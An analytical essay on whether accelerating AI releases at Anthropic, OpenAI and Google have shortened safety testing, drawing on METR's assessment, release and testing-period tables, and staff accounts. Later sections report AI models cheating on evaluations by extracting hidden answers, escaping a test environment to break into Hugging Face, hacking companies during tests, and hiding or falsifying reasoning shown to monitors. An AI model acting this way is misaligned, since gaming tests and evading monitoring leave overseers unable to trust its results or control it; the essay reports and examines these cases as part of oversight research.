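Kwa had only published figures to work with, but from 12 August to 29 October 2026 a METR team could examine Anthropic's internal records. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company invited METR in as it prepared to sell shares to the public. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work. The team did not test any unreleased models.

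Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the speed-up were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

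That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that it covers only possible errors in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR varied the analysis, for example by changing its assumption about how task difficulty was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any change, to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

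Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. A slow period at Anthropic before October 2025 would also exaggerate the change, because a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration.

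Anthropic may also have made one large jump and then continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone could support this reading, with the jump at Mythos Preview. Newer, unreleased Anthropic models make it less plausible, because their scores kept rising at the faster rate. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a 1.63-fold acceleration also fitted quite well. Reviewers would already have faced the problem of a single jump, but with a lasting acceleration, each model they test would be a bigger step from the last unless releases came closer together.

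METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it calls this judgment highly uncertain, and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

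If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. Kwa's estimate for research as a whole is also 1.8, but this is probably a coincidence, because Kwa estimated the speed of research in the spring and METR measured how fast test scores rose up to October.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result and estimates a much larger gain per researcher, about 10 times. Cotra works at METR but not on this assessment. A model improves through better methods and more computing power for training. Only the methods have sped up, so they must be improving perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two count equally, labour must have grown by the square of the speed-up in methods, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research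 also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes even more labour than that.

Cotra's figure of 10 is close to the average of 12 from informal Slack polls at Anthropic, where staff voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made them. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence, and the 2025 trial supports that judgment. The gap between Kwa's 2.5 and Cotra's 10 partly reflects better models, since Kwa's figure is for the spring and Cotra's is for the autumn. But much of it must come from the assumptions, because even a true doubling of research speed needs only a 3.5-fold gain under the formula Kwa uses.

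Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic controlled what METR could publish. The company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. The missing material includes estimates of progress in training methods and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing so much of the acceleration to AI are also missing.

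Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. Readers therefore have one disputed index and the judgment of people who have seen more of the evidence. There is some reason to trust that judgment. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so their expectations are unlikely to have led them to find one. METR also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during the process and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. But METR depends on companies for this access, and it acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised the redactions.

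Anthropic also cancelled a check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. It did so midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check might have given METR its most direct evidence of whether safety work was keeping up.

The company's public account had been more cautious than its private one. The report it published in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that report.

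The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety framework uses it as a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said that they might already have crossed the early warning threshold. An index with a plausible range of 1.1 to 2.9 cannot show whether a company is above or below 2, so applying the threshold depends on judgment.

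*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though staff described early signs that this was coming.

### Why build time is still unmeasured

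None of this work measures how long a product feature takes to build. METR's trials timed single coding tasks, and their participants worked on open-source software, not at a lab. A trial that starts timing when a developer already has a task would not measure the time that Wu's team saves on planning or the delays between tasks, such as waiting for a decision or for another team.

METR's assessment is about models, which can improve twice as fast without any feature reaching users sooner. It still matters to safety review because, if capabilities are growing at twice the old rate, a six-week testing period now covers as much change as twelve weeks did before October 2025. Testers who started with an early checkpoint would have more to recheck at the end, even if the lab had not cut their time.

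The research group Epoch AI has come closest to measuring product work. It used three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each of 7,524 changes merged into the public code of OpenAI's Codex from April 2025 to June 2026. On a small but growing share of working days, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. The hours are AI estimates, but the code belongs to a real product at a leading lab. The estimates don't show how much sooner features reach users, because an engineer who merges 24 hours' worth of work in a day may have finished one feature early or added a little to each of six that could still take months to release.

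## Release dates and testing periods on the record

Release dates are public, unlike build times, so anyone can measure how often labs release new models. The table lists the main releases by OpenAI and Anthropic since 2023, with some of Google's for comparison.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 (14 Mar), GPT-4 Turbo (6 Nov) | Claude (14 Mar), Claude 2 (11 Jul), Claude 2.1 (21 Nov) | PaLM 2 (10 May), Gemini 1.0 (6 Dec) |
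| 2024 | GPT-4o (13 May), o1-preview (12 Sep), o1 (5 Dec) | Claude 3 (4 Mar), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 Jun), upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (22 Oct) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (15 Feb), Gemini 2.0 Flash (11 Dec) |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 (27 Feb), o3 and o4-mini (16 Apr), GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5.1 (12 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb), Claude 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 Mar), Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov) |
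| 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (26 Jun, restricted) | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Mythos Preview (7 Apr, partners only), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (9 Jun), Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 Sep), Opus 5.5 (22 Sep), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 Nov) | Gemini 4 Argon (13 Oct) |

The table leaves out small, specialised and developer-only models, and most of what OpenAI released in 2026. For GPT-5.6 Sol and for the Fable and Mythos models from June onwards, the date listed is the day METR published its evaluation. METR now usually publishes on launch day. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 on 22 September (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026), and METR published its evaluation the same day.

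Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of launch, after the US government placed export controls on them. Masnick (2026) reported that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The government also restricted the public release of GPT-5.6, according to the essay *Beware delaying public deployment*.

### How far the release interval has fallen

These are the average numbers of days between one listed release and the next, with each gap counted in the year of the later release:

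| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 237 | 126 |
| 2024 | 132 | 112 |
| 2025 | 74 | 80 |
| 2026 | – | 58 |

The 2023 figures are based on only one gap between releases for OpenAI and two for Anthropic. The table's 58-day average for Anthropic in 2026 is too high because it omits Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. Including them lowers the average to 44 days, or to 50 if Mythos Preview doesn't count as a release. By any of these averages, Anthropic's release interval has fallen by more than half since 2023. OpenAI's fell by more than two thirds between 2023 and 2025.

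The time between whole-number generations has changed much less. Google took 371 days to go from Gemini 1.0 to the first Gemini 2.0 model, another 342 to reach Gemini 3 Pro, and another 329 to reach Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic took 444 days to go from Claude 3 to Claude 4, and another 383 to reach Fable 5. Most of the extra releases are updates within a generation.

The labs have also changed how they number their models. OpenAI took 877 days to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and in between it released GPT-4o and the first models that reason at length before answering, o1 and o3. It later went from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 in 197 days, or about 49 days per step. Counting only the numbers after "GPT" would therefore show very little activity in 2024 and a rush in 2026.

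Many of the updates are small. In its tests of chemical and biological risk, Anthropic found only modest differences between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, which had come out three weeks earlier. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share a model, so counting them separately would raise the number of launches but not the number of models to test.

But a small change in version number can also accompany a large change in the model. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, though the number had risen by only 0.1. Even a minor update takes reviewers' time, because the lab still has to test its safeguards, write a system card and decide whether to release it. The fall in the release interval therefore overstates how much faster models are changing, but it fairly measures how much more often labs have to run the review process.

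### Documented testing periods

Testing periods are much harder to find than release dates. The next table draws on METR's accounts of its own work and on *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Dashes mark missing information.

| Model | Evaluator | Length of access | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (Feb 2025) | METR | one week before release | earlier checkpoint |
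| o3 and o4-mini (Apr 2025) | METR | "relatively short" | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | outside evaluators | one week | – |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | METR | four weeks before release | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Sep 2025) | Apollo Research, UK AI Security Institute | one week or less | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Apr 2026) | METR | a limited window in March | early checkpoint |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Jun 2026) | METR | – | – |
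| GPT-5.6 Sol (Jun 2026) | METR | – | final checkpoint |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Sep 2026) | METR | 10 business days | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Sep 2026) | METR | 10 business days | – |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (Nov 2026) | METR | observations dated 23 September | early snapshot |

Only six of the eleven entries give the length of the testing period. METR (2026) lists in detail what OpenAI provided for GPT-5.6 Sol, including the final checkpoint, a version without guardrails and the model's raw reasoning, but does not say how many days the testing lasted. OpenAI says it gave outside testers early checkpoints of GPT-5 but does not say for how long, though METR separately disclosed that it had four weeks.

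Disclosure of testing periods varies even among METR's reports on Anthropic's models. METR (2026) lists access through the API, the connection that software developers use, among its evidence on Mythos 5 but does not give the number of days. Its reports on the next two Anthropic models in the table do. Readers therefore have no starting figure for judging whether Anthropic's testing periods grew or shrank over the summer.

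Charnock and colleagues surveyed published evaluation reports and found that outside testers usually get days rather than weeks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most such evaluations. No company appeared to have given more than that, and the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. The survey covers only what companies and evaluators had made public by January 2026, so it would miss any lab that gave more time without announcing it.

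METR's four weeks of access to GPT-5 just met that standard of 20 business days. It had half that time with Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and a quarter with GPT-4.5. METR tested o3 with only simple agent scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task). TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR expected that more effort would have brought out better performance.

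The number of days is only a rough measure of how much an evaluator could learn. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, the model's developer, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. It used its own tests as a supplement. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) ran five tasks, also over 10 business days. Charnock and colleagues think that richer information can partly make up for a short testing period, because testers understand their results sooner, but they note that testers with very little time cannot read much of it.

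Access to the final model doesn't guarantee a usable result either. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, meaning how long people need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it dropped those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three reliable, so it relied instead on scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

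Longer testing periods usually mean that evaluators test an earlier version of the model. To give them 20 business days without delaying the launch, a lab has to hand over a checkpoint at least four weeks before release, and it may keep changing the model in the meantime. Charnock and colleagues warn that the version tested may then differ too much from the one customers get. METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and received it only seven days before release. A lab could freeze the model during testing, but each day of testing would then delay the launch.

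All of these periods are for outside evaluators. The labs' own staff start earlier and have more time, so an outside tester's one week is only part of the safety review, but it is the part that does not depend on the lab's judgment of its own product.

### Late, missing and corrected documents

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an experimental model and published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. Until then, people could use Google's strongest model without a public account of its safety tests. *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a wiki page on the labs' practices, notes that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report. OpenAI justified this by saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

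Both companies relied on labels they had chosen themselves. Calling a model "experimental" doesn't reduce what users can do with it, and a lab decides which of its own models are at the frontier. OpenAI's reason was better, since a model weaker than those already on sale probably adds little risk. Google's case for waiting was weak, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was its most capable model when it came out.

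The most recent launches compare well with these. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 is dated 22 September 2026, the day of the launch, and METR's summary came out the same day. Google has published a separate safety and security report on Gemini 4 Argon. These examples come from the largest releases, which get the most outside attention, so they don't rule out gaps for smaller models.

A document that appears on time may still contain mistakes. On 25 June 2026, 16 days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the models' system card. The executive summary had called the alignment risk "low", while the detailed section called it "very low". The card had also described a change to one benchmark's grading that was not yet in place when Anthropic ran the published tests.

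The first of these mistakes could have misled a careful reader. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Anyone comparing that card with the uncorrected summary from June would have seen "low" in both and missed the change. The correction doesn't show that Anthropic wrote the card in a hurry. But system cards now run to hundreds of pages, and when a lab publishes a new one every few weeks, its staff have less time to check each one against the last.

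### How long outside reviews take to appear

METR now publishes its reports on individual models much sooner after launch than it used to. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a dated list of its evaluations since 2023. Comparing those dates with the models' launch dates shows a delay of 86 days for GPT-4o, 132 days for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 39 days for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reports on GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Opus 5.5 all appeared on launch day. METR had also published its o1-preview report on launch day, in September 2024, but same-day reports have become normal since the summer of 2025.

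A report published at launch may describe a model as it was some time earlier. METR dated its observations on Mythos 5.2 to 23 September and published them 47 days later, on 9 November. By then it had also published a longer assessment of Anthropic, based on much more internal information, and it referred readers to that assessment for a better picture. Part of such a delay is administrative, because METR drafts the summary, Anthropic can edit it, and METR approves the final text for the system card.

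Reviews that go beyond a single model take longer. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that covered its models as of 15 July. METR reviewed two sections of it, and the reviews appeared on 20 October and 5 November, 97 and 113 days after the July date. Anthropic had released two newer sets of models before the first review appeared, and it released a third four days after the second review.

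Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. They guessed that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This reasoning becomes less reassuring as models become more capable, and more capable models were on sale before anyone outside the company could read the report.

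The same problem affects METR's November warning that the July models might have crossed a risk threshold. METR shares drafts with the lab, so the lab can act on such a warning before it becomes public. But customers, investors and regulators without special access learned of this one almost four months late.

Anthropic caused some of the delay. It did not finish writing the risk report until August, so METR could not review it before then. Anthropic also had the right to check the reviews before publication. It could have blocked publication of the October review, though it removed nothing. The dates do not show how the remaining weeks were divided between analysis, writing and waiting.

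### Whether faster releases have meant shorter reviews

If shorter release intervals were squeezing outside testing, models that followed quickly on their predecessors should have had shorter testing periods. Six models in the tables have both numbers:

| Model | Days since the lab's previous listed release | Outside access, in calendar days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 84 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87 | 7 |
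| GPT-5 | 113 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55 | 7 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 84 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 14 |

Six models are too few to show whether faster releases mean less testing, and the evaluators were not the same for all six. The correlation between the two columns is about 0.4, which would fit that idea, but without GPT-5 it is about −0.4, which would mean that faster releases come with more testing. Opus 5.5 had the shortest interval of the six, at 21 days, yet METR had as much time with it as with Mythos 5.1.

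The strongest evidence that reviews have become shorter comes from GPT-4. OpenAI stated in 2023 that it had spent more than six months making the model safer between the end of training and release. Anthropic's average interval between releases is now less than a third of that. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI used those six months to improve the model's behaviour as well as test it, and labs now do much of this work during training. Anthropic also works on several models at once, while OpenAI was preparing only one at the time.

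Overlapping reviews put more pressure on evaluators. METR published its summary of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and its summary of Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and dated its observations on Mythos 5.2 to 23 September. During the same weeks, another METR team was examining Anthropic's internal records. Even if each testing period was as long as before, evaluators on this schedule have little time between models to build new tests. METR had already written in June that it could not establish an upper limit on the capabilities of Mythos 5 without developing more hard tasks.

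### Internal use and the gap between internal and public models

A lab can release models more often without shortening the time its staff have each one before the public does. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company published its system card. METR had finished its observations on an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 at least 47 days before that model's launch. By Little's law, from queueing theory, the average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays. If a model typically spends about 47 days inside the company and Anthropic releases one every 44 days, about one unreleased model is in use at any time, on average. If the interval fell to 22 days and internal use stayed at 47, there would be about two.

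The delay can be much longer for a large jump in capability. Fable 5, the first publicly available model in Mythos Preview's class, came out 105 days after employees received Mythos Preview. It became unavailable within days of its release.

Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public*, published in November 2026, estimated how much stronger Anthropic's internal models were than its public ones, which a delay in days does not show. The estimate uses a chart in METR's assessment of Anthropic that places both sets of models on the benchmark index METR used to measure the acceleration. The chart dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it. Brinton compared the best internal model with the best public one on each day from late February to late September 2026 and found an average gap of about 5 points, or 5.4 after allowing for the period when Fable was unavailable.

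The estimate covers one company over seven months. It begins just as Mythos Preview reached Anthropic's staff, when the gap had suddenly widened, so a longer period would probably give a lower average. But some employees may use a model before most of their colleagues can, so the gap between the public and the best-informed people inside the company may be larger than 5 points. Because there is no matching figure for 2024 or 2025, the estimate does not show that the gap has grown.

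There is still a reason to expect the gap to grow. It is roughly the time a model spends inside the lab multiplied by the speed at which scores are rising. If scores rise by 1 point a month and models stay internal for three months, the gap is 3 points. If scores start to rise by 2 points a month, the gap grows to 6 points, even if models stay internal for the same three months. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, so the company would have had to halve the time between internal use and public release to keep the gap from growing.

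More time for safety review before public release would widen the gap further, unless it also delayed internal use. *Beware delaying public deployment* raises this objection and tentatively recommends against holding models back for testing unless AI development also slows down. The objection is strong when the main risk comes from what a lab's own staff and systems do with a model, because testing that delays only customers' access leaves that risk in place. It is weaker when the risk is misuse by outsiders. For example, the jailbreak that preceded the shutdown of Fable 5 concerned the safeguards on a public product, and further testing of those safeguards before launch could have found it.

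Outside testers are also poorly placed to examine internal use. METR noted in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that a model might learn to evade the company's monitoring instead of behaving better, and that the usual pre-release tests could not rule this out, which would require deep access to internal systems. METR lacked such access to Mythos 5.2 when it wrote its September observations, which it based on API access and some information from Anthropic. By the time the public got that model in November, most of Anthropic's staff had apparently been able to use a newer one, labelled "Model 4" in METR's chart, for about six weeks.

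## Accounts from staff and outside testers

Since 2024, staff and outside testers have told reporters, usually anonymously, what testers skipped and whether anyone at the lab objected. Published dates show only how long a tester had a model. Early complaints were that public launches left too little time for testing. In 2026, staff and testers have increasingly worried about models that only the labs' own staff can use.

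### The launch of GPT-4o

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and began rolling it out to paying customers that day. Two months later, three people familiar with the launch told The Washington Post that some of the safety team had felt pressure to rush their tests to meet a launch date the company's leaders had set. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began, according to the Post's story, which the Sun Journal also carried. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

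GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework for catastrophic risks. Testers fitted the evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees.

A representative of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed that the team had a single week for the tests. He called the timing "squeezed" but said it had been enough to complete them. In April, he and the company's leaders had agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also held dry runs and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to stand by, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company hadn't cut corners and would allow more time in future.

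Both sides agree on the facts but disagree about whether a week of testing was enough. The fallback makes the party invitation look less reckless, since OpenAI had something to launch whatever the tests found. But it also meant that a bad result would have changed which version OpenAI released, but probably not the launch date. The team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, which examines the results and advises the company's leaders, that it would have little time for its review. The employees who complained had expected the model to pass, so they objected to the process, not to a danger that the tests had missed.

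Two former employees made similar complaints under their own names. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates, but he had left in February and could not have seen GPT-4o's final tests. The public had no full account to compare with these complaints until 8 August, 87 days after the launch, when OpenAI published its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024).

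This happened nine months before Anthropic released the first version of Claude Code. A fixed launch date was enough to cut the time for testing, even without coding agents.

### The Financial Times report of April 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for evaluating new models from months to "just days". The newspaper's eight sources were OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Some testers expected to have less than a week to test o3, which OpenAI was about to release. One person involved in testing it called the hurry "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster".

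For comparison, Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4, and that one person familiar with the work said some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. This is the most worrying detail in the report, because a one-week test would have ended long before the discovery. A week may still be enough for some models, since GPT-4's testers had little earlier work to build on and a later team might look for the same capabilities on its first day.

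The sources also complained that OpenAI sometimes tested earlier checkpoints instead of the models it released. A former technical employee called it bad practice to release a model different from the one evaluated, according to Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. At least one outside tester, METR, did receive an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, but outsiders would need to test both versions to know whether the difference mattered.

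A third complaint is that OpenAI may not be keeping its commitment to test specially trained versions of its models, which would show what someone might achieve by training one further on, say, virology. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, said publicly that if OpenAI wasn't keeping this commitment, people deserved to know. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* notes that the safety report for o3-mini gave such a result only for the older GPT-4o. Readers can check this in OpenAI's own report, without relying on an anonymous source.

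OpenAI mainly argued in its defence that it needed less time because it had automated some of its tests. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI added that no agreed standard required extra training of this kind, and that it used the best available methods and described them openly. Automation is a reasonable explanation for shorter testing, since an automated test can finish in hours. It is a weaker answer to Adler, because the extra training requires new datasets and outside experts, which are harder to automate than a benchmark.

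Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and many other articles repeated the story within days, but they all rely on the same eight people. TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* reports separate support from METR, which said publicly that it had less time to test o3 than it had for o1.

The eight were probably right about that spring, but "months to days" oversimplifies the trend. GPT-4o's main tests had already taken just a week in 2024, and METR had four weeks with GPT-5 a few months after the report. GPT-4's six months of testing look more like an exception than a normal practice that OpenAI later abandoned.

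Insiders also describe cases in which testing delayed a launch. Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 10 days in early 2025 because its red team could not tell whether the model was safe. Logan Graham, who leads that team, described the episode on the record, according to Hvylya. Labs prefer their staff to tell this kind of story, but this one shows that testers at one lab could delay a release.

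### Testers' complaints in July 2026

Outside testers made a similar complaint a year later. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some said they now had far less time before a release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several testers often had to share one connection to a model and reached its usage cap before they could finish large tests. The number of days of access can therefore overstate how much testing they did.

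The claim is hard to check because Axios didn't say how many testers complained or which models they meant, and METR's reports on the leading models of that June don't include how long it had access to them. In September, however, METR got more time with two Anthropic models than in the worst cases the testers described.

Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that labs give testers access voluntarily and that "you have to stay on their good side". If he is right, testers who still need access have a reason to complain less. The problem could then be worse than public complaints suggest, even though dissatisfied people are generally the most likely to talk to reporters.

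### The open letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". By that evening it had 1,134 signatures, 867 of them named, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic's staff accounted for 533 and OpenAI's for 330. A slightly later count, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, put the signers at 9.8% of Anthropic's workforce, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff, though these shares are rough because the workforce figures came from LinkedIn.

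The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, and they made no claims about testing periods or release decisions. The signatures therefore show that the signers want the option of slowing down later, but they are very little evidence of how the signers' employers test their models.

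The 70 public comments are more useful. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams "have to sprint" to prevent new risks every few months. Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous, but said he had seen it put pressure on labs to cut corners on safety. Jon Wolverton of Google felt that competition was pushing all the labs to minimise their work on catastrophic risks. None of the three named a test that a lab had skipped or shortened.

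Alex Cloud, a researcher at Anthropic, connected the worry to coding agents in his comment. A year earlier he wrote his own code, but now he gives Claude high-level instructions and it runs the experiments. He expects this trend to continue and thinks it could eventually make AI development far faster, with people hardly involved, and he doesn't think the world is ready for that. Boris Cherny of Claude Code also signed.

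Signing the letter took less courage than talking to the Financial Times had, because Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the companies "could just stop", as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reports. The signers' answer was that a lab that slows down alone loses ground to the others. Other critics suspected the large labs of wanting rules that would keep out competitors. Since the letter suits the employers so well, it isn't evidence that their staff are in revolt.

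### From public release to internal use

A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. The models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan (2026) writes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that one was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a stronger research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A review just before public release would not have covered the prototype.

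Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, concluded that public release was "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable misaligned model could do damage during training or internal tests. OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

In September several researchers spoke under their own names. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He had signed the July letter. Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic backed parts of his account, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said the company had no plan yet for aligning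 superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said researchers had no reliable way to align these systems.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a post that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). He works directly on the problem, and his claim is easier to assess because he made it under his own name. He was describing a lack of methods, however, and more testing time would help only if testers knew how to use it.

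Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, criticised how labs handle their models internally at a briefing on 29 September. Chan said that models inside the labs had not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that the labs had often not put internal safeguards in place. He also said that published evaluations might not reflect how labs had actually used their models (Gioino 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Neither man works at a lab, and Chan linked the missing safeguards to "some of the recent incidents" without naming one.

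The labs had already confirmed part of this. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and its report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing. Anthropic said that when its models hacked three companies during tests, they were running without the monitoring and filters used on public versions.

But testers often switch safeguards off deliberately, so the admissions prove only that some dangerous tests ran without them. Outsiders have little evidence for or against the broader charge that employees' everyday use is equally unprotected.

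### The Axios report of November 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest unreleased models can be released safely. It cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. The sources said the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies, or whether to train new ones at all.

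Two dozen is a lot of sources for a news story, but the article doesn't say how many of them work at the labs. Even if all of them did, they would be about 0.15% of the two companies' combined staff of roughly 16,000. Their accounts can establish that the debate is happening, but we have only their word that "many" colleagues share their view.

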